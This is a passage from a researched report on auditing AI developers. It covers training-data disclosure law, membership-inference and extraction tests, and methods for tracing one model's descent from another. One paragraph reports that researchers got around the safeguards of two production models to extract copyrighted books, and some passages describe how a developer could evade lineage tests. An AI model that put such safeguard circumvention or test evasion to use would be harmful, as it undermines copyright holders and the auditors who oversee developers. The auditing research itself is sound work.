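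Sokhansanj thinks the property claim has some force, because the law applies to models that companies built before it existed, when they may reasonably have expected secrecy. But OpenAI and Anthropic published their disclosures without apparent difficulty, so it is harder to argue that compliance must expose valuable secrets. In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

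The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November the court had not published a decision, and the duty to disclose was still in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could undermine other disclosure laws too. A win for California might still do little for auditors, because the state defends the law partly by stressing how little detail it requires. A ruling that accepted this argument would give developers no reason to publish more.

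### Whether more detail would help

Some critics doubt that fuller lists would solve the problem. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why the developer chose it, or how anyone could contest the choice. Developers assemble datasets through trial and error, then document the work as a tidy sequence of steps. A summary also leaves out the order in which a crawler visits pages, and Orr cites research showing that this order can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites.

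AB 2013's questions about purpose and processing come closer to covering the reasons behind a dataset, but a developer can answer them in a sentence. Neither law requires a developer to disclose what the reward signal favoured or who approved the data. To find out, an auditor needs records made at the time, even if the developer has a perfect score from the Lab.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that copyright holders need training data summaries to see whether companies respected their wishes, and that privacy watchdogs need them to assess whether models learned from sensitive data. It also rejects the idea that writing them is too burdensome, since small teams such as the one behind Apertus have done it well.

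Orr is right that these documents have limits, but that is a weak reason to accept vague ones. A specific answer commits the developer to a claim that logs, a lawsuit or later tests could show to be false. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped users' comments to train Claude. If Anthropic had published the domain list that the EU form requires, Reddit could have checked whether it was listed and compared the answer with its server logs. The AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.

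## Testing from outside whether particular data were used

If a developer's training summary names no websites, an auditor can still look for traces of a particular site in the model. Training makes a model slightly better at predicting the texts it learned from, and sometimes the model can reproduce them word for word. There are five kinds of test for such traces.

| Test | What the auditor measures | Access to the model | What else it takes |
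|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether the model predicts one text better than expected | Token probabilities | Similar unseen texts and, ideally, a reference model |
| Dataset inference | The same, over many texts | Usually token probabilities | Unseen texts from the same source |
| Planted strings | How a random string ranks among its alternatives | Token probabilities | A string planted before the developer collected the data |
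| Extraction | Whether the model reproduces a long passage | Text output, though probabilities reveal more | A copy of the passage |
| Cut-off probe | How recent the model's knowledge is | Text output, with web search off | Questions about dated events |

### Testing a single text

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, posed the basic problem: given one record and the ability to query a model, decide whether the record was in the training data. With a language model, the auditor feeds in the text and notes the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. For a text d of n tokens, the average is:

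L(d) = (1/n) × sum of log p(each token | the tokens before it)

The closer L is to zero, the easier the model finds the text. But a text can be easy simply because it is formulaic, like a cookie notice. Stronger tests therefore subtract the result from a reference model, which should resemble the target as closely as possible but never have seen the text:

score(d) = L_target(d) − L_reference(d)

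The auditor flags the text if its score exceeds a threshold, set so that only, say, 1% of unseen texts would exceed it.

Membership inference works only moderately well, even with many reference models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion weights and used 128 reference models for each test. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. For models trained with the usual single pass over the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one model, 713 were training texts; guessing would have found about 500.

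In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the test under nearly ideal conditions. Ai2 publishes the exact order of the training data for its OLMo 2 1B model, so the team could repeat the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining and swap in their own documents. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. As the reference, they used Ai2's original model, which was trained on the same data apart from the swaps.

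For new documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767, but the test detected only 3.8% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. Without a reference model, the best AUC was 0.566. For scientific papers, the hit rate rose from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight, although the figures for repeated papers are based on only about 100 pairs each. The type of text also mattered. The test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange when the team set the threshold using other StackExchange posts. This is encouraging for auditing the use of forum data, but no outsider would have such a good reference model.

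How easily training data can be detected also depends on the stage of training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that covers pretraining and post-training, reports a best AUC of 0.68 and finds curated mathematics the easiest material to detect. Fine-tuning data can be much easier to detect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports detecting 66.3% of fine-tuning texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, though on GPT-2, a small, very old model.

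A low false-alarm rate can make a positive result look stronger than it is. Suppose a test has a 10% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and the auditor starts out thinking there is a one-in-ten chance that the developer used a certain text. Of 1,000 such texts, 100 would be in the training data, and the test would flag 10 of them. It would also flag 9 of the 900 others. The chance that a flagged text was in the training data is therefore:

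10 / (10 + 9) ≈ 53%

The share of flagged documents that are false alarms rises when fewer of the candidates were in the training data. Banaei and colleagues calculate that if only 0.2% of the candidates had been in the training data, more than 99% of the documents their test flagged would be false alarms.

### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence about single texts can add up to strong evidence about a collection. In dataset inference, the auditor pairs each suspect text with a similar text that the developer can't have used, and takes the difference D between their scores. If the developer used neither, the differences should average about zero. The auditor tests this with:

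t = mean(D) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. In the OLMo experiment, the mean was 0.0221 and s was 0.0309. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the auditor needs about:

n = [(1.645 + 0.84) × 0.0309 / 0.0221]² ≈ 12.1

Rounded up, that is 13 pairs. The number depends on the quality of the reference here too. The test needed 14 pairs with a model that Ai2 had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public checkpoint from before the last stage of training.

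These small numbers depend on a fair comparison. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers, none of which they had inserted into the training data, with unseen StackExchange posts. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. The model had trained on other papers, which made all papers easier for it to predict. This effect was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper, and testing more papers would not remove it. An auditor who compared posts from a patients' forum with posts about cars could make the same mistake if the developer had trained on a different medical forum.

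Many commercial APIs do not return the token probabilities that these calculations need. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for services that let customers fine-tune a model. The auditor compares the model's completions before and after fine-tuning, which tend to change more for texts in its original training data. On GPT-3.5, the p-value was 0.00006 for books believed to be in the training data and 0.711 for books that were not. The books came from a 2024 benchmark. Hayes and colleagues criticise evaluations from that period for using publication dates to decide which texts a model had seen, so the age of the books may explain part of the gap.

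### Why a positive result may not be proof

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weakness is fundamental. The false-alarm rate that matters is how often the test would flag a text if the developer had trained the same model without it. To measure that rate, an auditor would have to retrain the model many times without the text. Outsiders lack the data and money to do this for a commercial model, so they have to estimate the rate from other texts.

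One option is to compare the texts in question with texts published after the model's cut-off date, which it can't have seen. But newer texts mention newer events and may differ in style, so a model can predict the older ones more accurately without having trained on them. Auditors can reduce these differences by comparing texts from just before and just after the cut-off. That works only for texts from those few weeks, and even the earlier ones may be missing from the training data if the developer last collected data from the site a year before.

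An author could instead offer unpublished drafts for comparison, but drafts are usually less polished than finished work, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was not trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because the web is full of reviews and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter.

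Developers could use such weaknesses against an auditor in court. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests which correctly identify a training example often also flag similar examples that the model was not trained on. A developer could run the auditor's test on those similar examples and show the court how often it was wrong.

Later work has answered part of the argument. Banaei and colleagues were able to do what Zhang's team had called impossible for commercial models because Ai2 had released everything they needed. However, an auditor who has all the training data can search it directly, so the experiment is more useful as a measure of how well these tests can work at their best. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating the missing comparison texts with a language model that imitates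 the author, then correcting for the differences between real and generated text, though the auditor then has to show that the correction works.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, give a formula that guarantees the false-alarm rate without any retraining. The auditor scores N unseen control texts in the same way as the suspect text and calculates:

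p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect text) / (N + 1)

If the suspect text scores higher than all 99 controls, p is 0.01. The guarantee holds only if the suspect text would have been interchangeable with the controls had the model not been trained on it. A developer would dispute that assumption for a text that the auditor picked after publication. The objection therefore still holds for ordinary texts and closed models. A positive result can justify demanding records from the developer, but it does not prove that the text was used in training.

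The objection no longer applies when part of the process is random in a known way. For example, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the random order of training data to trace one model to another. A website's owner can also add randomness deliberately.

### Planting random strings

Before publishing a page, the owner draws up a list of, say, 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the page. Once the model is out, the auditor calculates the model's L for every string on the list and ranks them. If the page never reached the model, the model knows nothing about which string the owner picked, and every rank is equally likely. The chance that the planted string is among the top k of N strings is therefore at most:

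p = k / N

A planted string that ranks first among 1,000 has a valid p-value of 0.001. The probability that the developer used the page also depends on the hit rate and the prior, so this p-value doesn't imply a 99.9% chance. With the 10% hit rate and one-in-ten prior from the earlier example, ranking first would raise the probability to about 92%.

The calculation requires the choice to be random and the string to be meaningless, so that nobody quotes or discusses it. The owner should also be able to prove which string they chose and what the alternatives were, for instance by giving a third party a hash of the list and the choice before publication. Anyone who plants 1,000 strings and reports only the best result should expect one to rank first by luck.

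The owner has to plant the string before the developer collects the data, so planting can't help with pages already in a model. The developer's cleaning software may also delete a string of gibberish. Zhang and colleagues describe watermarking as an alternative. The owner uses a secret random key to favour certain words throughout the text, and later checks whether the model favours them too. This can work even if only 5% of the training text carries the watermark, but the owner has to alter their writing.

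### Extracting memorised passages

If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage, its training data almost certainly contained that passage. The standard test gives the model 50 tokens of a text and checks whether it continues with the next 50. With access to token probabilities, the auditor can calculate the chance of an exact match without waiting for one to occur:

p = p(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × p(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × p(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

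Even if the model gave each of the 50 correct tokens a 90% probability, p would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Models rarely come close to that value of p on text they have not memorised.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 14 models using the full text of 200 books, and counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. Most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the Harry Potter novel's first few words, it generated an almost perfect copy of the book. Averages don't reveal such cases, since the same model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, the collection of pirated books from which the 200 books were taken.

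To check for false alarms, the team tried books published after Meta had trained the model. In their most detailed example, nothing except the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a trillionth of the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft had trained without whole copyrighted books. It could complete a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but these were quotations from sources such as the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Extraction shows that the training data contained a passage, but not where the developer got it. An auditor interested in one forum should therefore choose posts that appear nowhere else.

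Short passages produce far more false alarms. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cut-off. When asked for only 10 tokens, the model exactly completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones. Predictable wording could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

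The newer study also shows how much an auditor loses without token probabilities. It compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. Passages covering 68.5% of the older novel were more probable to the model than anything original in the newer one, which is good evidence of memorisation. But an auditor who could see only the model's answers would extract 12.3% of the older novel word for word, even with 100,000 attempts per passage.

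Commercial services add filters and train their models to refuse such requests, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered long stretches of books from four of them in August and September 2025. Their most successful runs on the first Harry Potter novel recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the book when simply asked, but the team had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1.

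These percentages cannot be used to rank the four developers, because the team used different settings for each model. The novel is also an unusually favourable case, and most of the team's experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure may reflect its safeguards more than how much it had memorised. All four models are now old, and the results are not evidence about their successors.

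### Probing the cut-off date

A cut-off probe estimates when a model's training data ends, but it can't identify which texts the data included. The auditor turns off web search, asks about events from successive months and looks for the point where the answers become no better than guesses. If the model reliably answers correctly about events after the developer's stated cut-off, either its training data included later text or the system prompt supplied the facts.

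Official cut-off dates are often imprecise. Zhang and colleagues note that developers may update a model without changing its stated cut-off, and that OpenAI has acknowledged using some data from after the official date. Different sources may also stop at different times, so a model trained on news from June may have been trained on nothing from a particular forum since the previous year. Probe results can only contradict a definite date, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give one.

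### When a test finds nothing

These tests can show that a developer used certain data, but a negative result doesn't show that the developer didn't use them. In the earlier example, with a 10% hit rate, the test would miss 90 of the 100 training texts and correctly leave 891 of the other 900 unflagged. The probability that an unflagged text was in the training data is 90 / 981, or about 9.2%, only slightly below the 10% probability before the test.

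Extraction can also miss text that a model was trained on. Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta, wrote *Sandman Slim*, which is in the Books3 dataset. Meta trained Llama models on Books3, yet Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of the novel from any model they tested, at a probability threshold of 1% or higher. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that models memorise only some of their training data, and auditors can't necessarily extract everything a model has memorised. Membership inference and extraction can also disagree. Among the 713 training texts that Hayes and colleagues correctly identified by membership inference, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

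The traces a document leaves in a model fade as training continues. In the OLMo experiment, documents inserted early in the final stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of that stage. Ai2's post-training recipe, however, preserved 89% of the average effect, so an auditor shouldn't assume that post-training has erased the evidence.

An auditor who finds no evidence that particular data were used should also report how often the test detects comparable texts that were used in training. Without that rate, readers can't judge whether the test would probably have detected the data. To establish that a developer did not use some data, an auditor needs records from the training run itself, such as the certificates that *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes.

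## Testing whether a model was built from another

A developer can also take in data indirectly, by starting from a model that someone else has trained. The new model inherits whatever went into the old one, including data the new developer never saw. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, naming the parent model is optional and nobody checks it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the models on the site documented no parent.

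A developer can build a model from another in two ways. The first is to reuse the other model's weights, by training them further or by merging, pruning or quantising them, which makes the new model a descendant of the original. The second is distillation, which means training separate weights on the original model's answers. The main tests are for detecting descent through weights, and they differ mostly in the access they need.

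| Test | Needed from the suspected parent | Needed from the suspect | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred weight patterns | Weights | Weights, with the same number of layers and the same width | Withstands reordering and rescaling, but not every attack |
| Calibrated fingerprints | Samples of the weights | Samples of the weights | Withstands some disguises; heavy retraining is out of scope |
| Training-order correlation | The order of its training data | Token probabilities, or a great many text answers | Works even if the method is public; damaging the model can defeat it |
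| Answer matching | Token probabilities | Text answers | Assumes that the developer does not try |

### The Solar Open 100B dispute

A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 centered on the simplest way of comparing weights. The government was backing five teams to build national AI models and planned to eliminate one that month. KoreaTechDesk reported that the science ministry counted a model as built from scratch only if its training began from random weights and could be traced throughout. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, published an analysis suggesting that one entry, Upstage's Solar Open 100B, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI.

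His main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the values passing through each layer. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers, treated as arrows, point in the same direction. It is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. The 96.8% figure is weak evidence that one model was built from the other, because LayerNorm weights are mostly positive, and two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction whatever their origin.

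Suppose two independent lists each contain n numbers with mean m and standard deviation s. Multiplying them element by element and adding up gives about n × m², because the deviations from the mean cancel out. The squared length of each list is about n × (m² + s²). The cosine similarity is therefore about:

m² / (m² + s²)

With m = 1 and s = 0.2, the similarity is 1 / 1.04, or about 0.96, for two models with no shared ancestry. A spread of 0.18 is enough to produce Ko's 96.8%. Subtracting each list's mean from its numbers before comparing the lists corrects this. For independent lists of 4,000 numbers, the similarity then falls to within a few hundredths of zero. This centred similarity is called the Pearson correlation.

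Upstage replied the next day with a public briefing for about 70 people from industry and government, also streamed online. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs, checkpoints and loss curves. According to KoreaTechDesk, the curves started at the high error expected of random weights and fell gradually, while scores on a standard knowledge test rose. Upstage also reported finding no overlap between the two models' learned patterns, using Pearson correlations.

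Kim also answered a claim that Upstage had reused GLM's tokenizer. According to figures he gave, reported by Digital Today, Solar's tokenizer had 196,000 entries and GLM's about 150,000, with some 80,000 in common. He put the overlap at 41% and said that related tokenizers generally share more than 70%. As a share of GLM's smaller vocabulary, the overlap is about 53%, still below the 70% he cited.

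News reports disagree about what Upstage's 0.0004% figure measured. KoreaTechDesk reported it as the share of Solar's parameters that matched GLM's, while Digital Today reported it as the share of the model made up by the disputed LayerNorm weights. The second reading is more plausible, since 0.0004% of 100 billion is 400,000, which is roughly how many LayerNorm weights a model of this size has, with a few thousand in each of several dozen sets. The size of the disputed part doesn't show whether the rest matches, so it doesn't support Kim's argument that the other 99.9996% was completely different.

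Sionic AI then revisited its claim in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, in a repository named "solar-vs-glm". The company gave the original similarity as 0.99 rather than 96.8%, and accepted that the shared positive mean can inflate it. It now argued that whether such a figure means anything depends on how other pairs of models score, which conceded the main statistical objection to the accusation.

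Ko's argument failed, but that did not show that Upstage had trained Solar from scratch. The logs and early checkpoints are much more direct evidence on that question, but Upstage chose what to show, and an auditor would still need to link them to the released weights. The ministry planned another round of verification before its evaluation in mid-January.

### Comparing weights

Other parts of a model can mislead in the same way as LayerNorm. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, deal with a similar problem in a model's large matrices. Each block of a typical language model adds a correction to the values passing through it, using one matrix to expand them and another to bring them back to their original width. Multiplying the two matrices gives a square matrix M. Training tends to give M a strong diagonal component, with much the same number all the way down, and it does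 so in unrelated models too. The test removes this component:

R = M − (trace(M) / d) × I

Here d is the width, trace(M) is the sum of the diagonal, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Thakur and Khoury also call this centring, although it removes the average of the diagonal rather than the average of all the numbers.

For example, if one model's M has the rows (−2, 0.5) and (−0.5, −2), and the other's has the rows (−2, 0.5) and (0.5, −2), their cosine similarity is 8 / 8.5, or about 0.94. Subtracting the shared −2 from the diagonals leaves only the off-diagonal numbers, whose cosine similarity is zero.

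The auditor computes R for every block in both models, finds the best match between blocks and averages the cosine similarities. This average, the lineage score, is near 1 for closely related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. To set a threshold, the auditor scores the suspected parent against models known to be independent of it, and calls the suspect related only if its score with the parent is higher than all of theirs.

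The main language-model test used small models of about 30 million weights, trained on children's stories. The 21 descendants had been fine-tuned, quantised or pruned, and the lowest score among them was 0.855, for a model with 70% of its weights removed. None of the 24 unrelated pairs scored above 0.004. The cosine similarity of the raw weights also separated the descendants from the unrelated pairs perfectly, so the test doesn't show that centring is necessary.

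The lineage score has an advantage over the ordinary comparison when someone disguises a copy. A developer can shuffle the internal units of a block, and in some designs rescale them, without changing the model's answers. Both changes cancel out when the two matrices are multiplied, so the lineage score stays the same. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the units of four well-known fine-tuned models, the ordinary comparison lost more than 93% of its signal.

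The method was also tested on public relatives of Meta's LLaMA 2 7B. Meta's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a fine-tuned version, scored 0.996. Code Llama, which Meta made by training the base model much further on code, scored only 0.336. The highest score among seven independently trained models with a compatible design was 0.0004. The paper's text puts all seven below 0.00005, but its table of results contradicts this. Even Code Llama scored far above the independent models, but with only seven of them for comparison, the p-value can't be lower than 1 / (7 + 1), or 0.125. An auditor who needs a smaller p-value has to find more independent models with a compatible design, and for many designs there are none.

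A determined developer might still evade detection. In an experiment on small networks, Thakur and Khoury adjusted a copy's weights to lower its score. This brought the score down to about that of an unrelated model and raised the copy's error by only 1.5%, but pushing the score reliably below that level raised the error by 12%. Nobody has established how much the same attack would raise a large language model's error.

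modelDNA is a practical tool for checking a suspect against many possible parents. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes, sampling the same positions in every model so that the samples can be compared. It then combines four signals:

- how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer
- the normalisation weights and biases
- the direct similarity of the sampled weights
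- the largest singular values of some matrices, which survive certain disguises that defeat the other signals

A statistical model turns these signals into a probability of shared descent. At 0.90 or above, the tool reports a match, and between 0.50 and 0.90 it reports suggestive but inconclusive evidence. If the tool can't compute a signal, it substitutes the average for unrelated models so that missing evidence does not count as a match. Bin Adil and Aamir designed it this way because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed descendant.

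The tool identified the right parent for all 13 test models whose publishers had documented the parent, and it reported no matches among 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. The 0.66 falls in the inconclusive range, although the paper describes that range as empty. Many of the 107 pairs share a model, so they aren't independent. Even if they were, zero errors would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 / 107, or 2.8%. The tool's probabilities also come from artificial examples, so an auditor should rely more on the ranking than on the exact probabilities.

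A verdict of "no match" needs particular care. modelDNA gave that verdict for SOLAR-10.7B, an older model than Solar Open 100B. SOLAR-10.7B's developer had made it by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool reported the layer mismatch, but an auditor who read only the verdict would have mistaken a documented descendant for an independent model.

Merged models are also difficult to test because they have several parents. Most merging methods take roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights, so the auditor can search for the mixture that best reproduces the suspect. For Monarch-7B, whose creator had published the proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were too alike and the merging method had added noise. The calculation also works only if the auditor has the right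 list of candidate parents.

Bin Adil and Aamir report every score alongside scores for unrelated models, partly because of an earlier dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, based on how the spread of their attention weights changed from layer to layer. Unrelated pairs scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7 on the same measure, which made the 0.927 figure more informative than Ko's. Huawei denied that Pangu derived from Qwen, and the analysis was later taken offline.

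### Testing without the suspect's weights

If the suspect model is available only through an API, the auditor has to infer its ancestry from its behaviour. Comparing answers directly is risky. Kuditipudi and colleagues examined a method that measures how often two models choose the same next token. Two independently trained models from the Pythia research family scored 0.80 because their training data were nearly the same, while one of those models and its fine-tuned descendant scored 0.77. Used as its designers intended, the method would have classed the independent pair as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

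Their own test uses something that unrelated models can't share by coincidence, the random order in which the suspected parent saw its training data. Models tend to remember recent texts slightly better than earlier ones, and descendants inherit this pattern. The auditor takes a sample of the parent's training texts and calculates:

ρ = rank correlation of [log p_suspect(text) − log p_reference(text)] with the text's position in training

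The baseline is an independent model, as in membership inference. If the parent's developer shuffled the data and the suspect has no connection to that training run, ρ should differ from zero only by chance, typically by about 1 / √n for n texts. With a million texts, that is about 0.001, so even a correlation of 0.01 is ten times the typical chance difference. The correlations in the experiments were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1.

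The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. All but six had a p-value of 10⁻⁸ or lower. Three of the weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. A developer could therefore evade the test this way, but would end up with a much worse model. Longer training on good data hid the signal less. An OLMo model trained on another 544 billion tokens still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, although the test needed 64 million tokens of queries.

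The test also exposed an apparent error in the public documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use. It was supposedly trained on a version of the data with duplicates removed. Its behaviour showed no correlation with the order of that data, but it correlated with the order of the version with duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). The model's publisher had probably uploaded the wrong weights or mislabelled them.

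If an API returns only text, the auditor can give the suspect model the start of each training passage and record whether it produces the correct next token. With three million passages and one answer to each, this test gave a p-value of 0.00016 on OLMo 7B itself. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not report results for the text-only test on fine-tuned descendants, where the signal would probably be weaker. A greater obstacle is that the test requires the training order, which few developers publish. They suggest that a developer could disclose the order of one harmless part of its data, such as Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could run the test.

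Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, need no training data. They use multiple-choice questions that the suspected parent consistently gets wrong. Unrelated models often agree on right answers, but are less likely to share a particular set of mistakes. From 3,000 exam questions the method picks 40 on which the parent prefers the same wrong option in most orderings of the answers, does so by a clear margin, and differs from an unrelated model. The auditor then puts each question to the suspect with the four options in four different orders, and calculates:

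A = answers matching the parent's choice / 160

In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B made the same choice as the base model on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen 3 1.7B, which comes from the same company but has different origins, matched the base model on 10.

The full benchmark had 56 public models and 770 pairs, 98 of them related. Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs with its threshold set to allow false alarms on at most 1% of unrelated pairs. It detected 93.5% in a second benchmark that varied system prompts, sampling settings and retrieved documents. The next-token method that Kuditipudi and colleagues criticised did little better than chance when some models used a chat format and others didn't. When every model received plain prompts, it ranked pairs slightly better than Stemma overall but detected fewer descendants at the 1% false-alarm rate.

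A 1% false-match rate may be too high for a broad search. An auditor who compared one suspect model with 36 unrelated candidates would have about a 30% chance of at least one false match, if the errors were independent. The benchmark's threshold came from the same model pairs used to report its results, so an auditor should set a threshold in advance using other models.

Stemma's most important assumption is that the developer does not try to evade it. Its questions come from a public exam set, so a developer could train the suspect model to answer them differently. Private questions would make this harder. The auditor also needs token probabilities from the suspected parent, so Stemma cannot test many closed models as possible parents, though the suspect can be closed.

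### Finding the direction, and the case of Composer 2

A match between two models doesn't show which came first. Both may also have been built from the same older model. Release dates help establish the order, but a company may publish a model long after training it.

Fine-tuning leaves a trace that can indicate direction. A child inherits its parent's improvement on the tasks the parent was trained for, then improves on a task of its own. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, measure this as:

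δ = average log p_child(answer) − average log p_parent(answer)

For the true parent, δ should be clearly positive on the child's new task and close to zero on the others. Across 25 small family trees, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time using the actual fine-tuning examples, compared with 17% or less for guessing. The method needs token probabilities, a list of every task used in fine-tuning and access to every model in the tree. An auditor of a commercial model will rarely have all of these.

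A stray record sometimes reveals which model another was built from faster than any test. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released Composer 2 without disclosing that the model was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A model identifier in Cursor's API traffic revealed the base.

The identifier showed both the parent and the direction of descent, which a similarity score can't do by itself. But finding it took luck, because a developer can easily rename an identifier. An identifier left over from an earlier version could also be wrong. An auditor who finds one should save the traffic with its date and then look for independent evidence. Because Kimi's weights are public, a test like Stemma could provide that evidence even without access to Composer's weights.

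### Why distillation is harder to prove

None of the weight comparisons can detect distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers. The student starts from random weights or some other base, and very different sets of weights can produce similar text, so its weights don't have to become similar to the teacher's. Thakur and Khoury trained students from scratch to imitate their small test models. The students agreed with their teachers somewhat more often than independent models did, but the students' average lineage score was 0.002, compared with 0.003 for the independent models.

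Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on QwQ's answers, which is a form of distillation, but did not start from QwQ's weights. If a weight test found no link between the two models, that result would correctly indicate that Olmo 3 does not descend from QwQ, but it would not be evidence against distillation.

Benchmark labels can obscure the difference between inheriting a model's weights and training on its outputs. The Stemma benchmark includes models described as distilled, such as a Mistral 7B model trained on reasoning from a version of DeepSeek R1. Zhang and colleagues count this model as related to Mistral, whose weights it inherited, and do not test whether it can be traced to DeepSeek. Stemma's success on such pairs is therefore no evidence that it can detect when one model was trained on another's outputs.

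Similar behaviour is weak evidence too, because it has several innocent explanations. Two models may have learned from the same public data, as the two Pythia models did, or from the same third model. Chatbot answers are common on the web, so a model trained on ordinary web crawls can pick up a rival's phrases, or even its name. A distinctive resemblance may justify asking for records, but it isn't enough to tell deliberate distillation from accidental exposure.

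The training-order test might do better in principle, since it can be used to detect any dependence on another model's training run, including dependence passed on through text. But nobody has shown that the signal survives distillation into a new model. If it did, a positive result would no longer prove that the suspect model had inherited weights, and the auditor would need a weight test to distinguish inherited weights from distillation.

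An accuser that runs the teacher model's API has better evidence in its own logs. The logs can show that particular accounts collected millions of answers, but not that anyone trained a model on them. Evidence of the training is in the accused developer's files, such as dataset records that name the model that produced each answer.

The teacher's developer could also plant random strings in the answers it sends to suspicious accounts, as a website's owner can in its pages. A positive result would still show only that the answers reached the model's training data, because someone else could have collected and published them first.

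## Finding out what training rewarded and who decided

Tests of a model's outputs and weights can sometimes link it to particular texts or to an earlier model. They are much less useful for finding out what the developer's reward signals favoured, and they cannot show who approved the result. For both, an auditor depends heavily on the developer's records and has to distinguish what the developer intended from what it did.

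### Published intentions and actual rewards

Several developers publish a document that sets out how their models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026, before using it in any training. These documents state what the developer intends. If a developer trains on one, someone still has to turn its sentences into scores, for instance by having another model grade answers against them, and then combine those scores with others.

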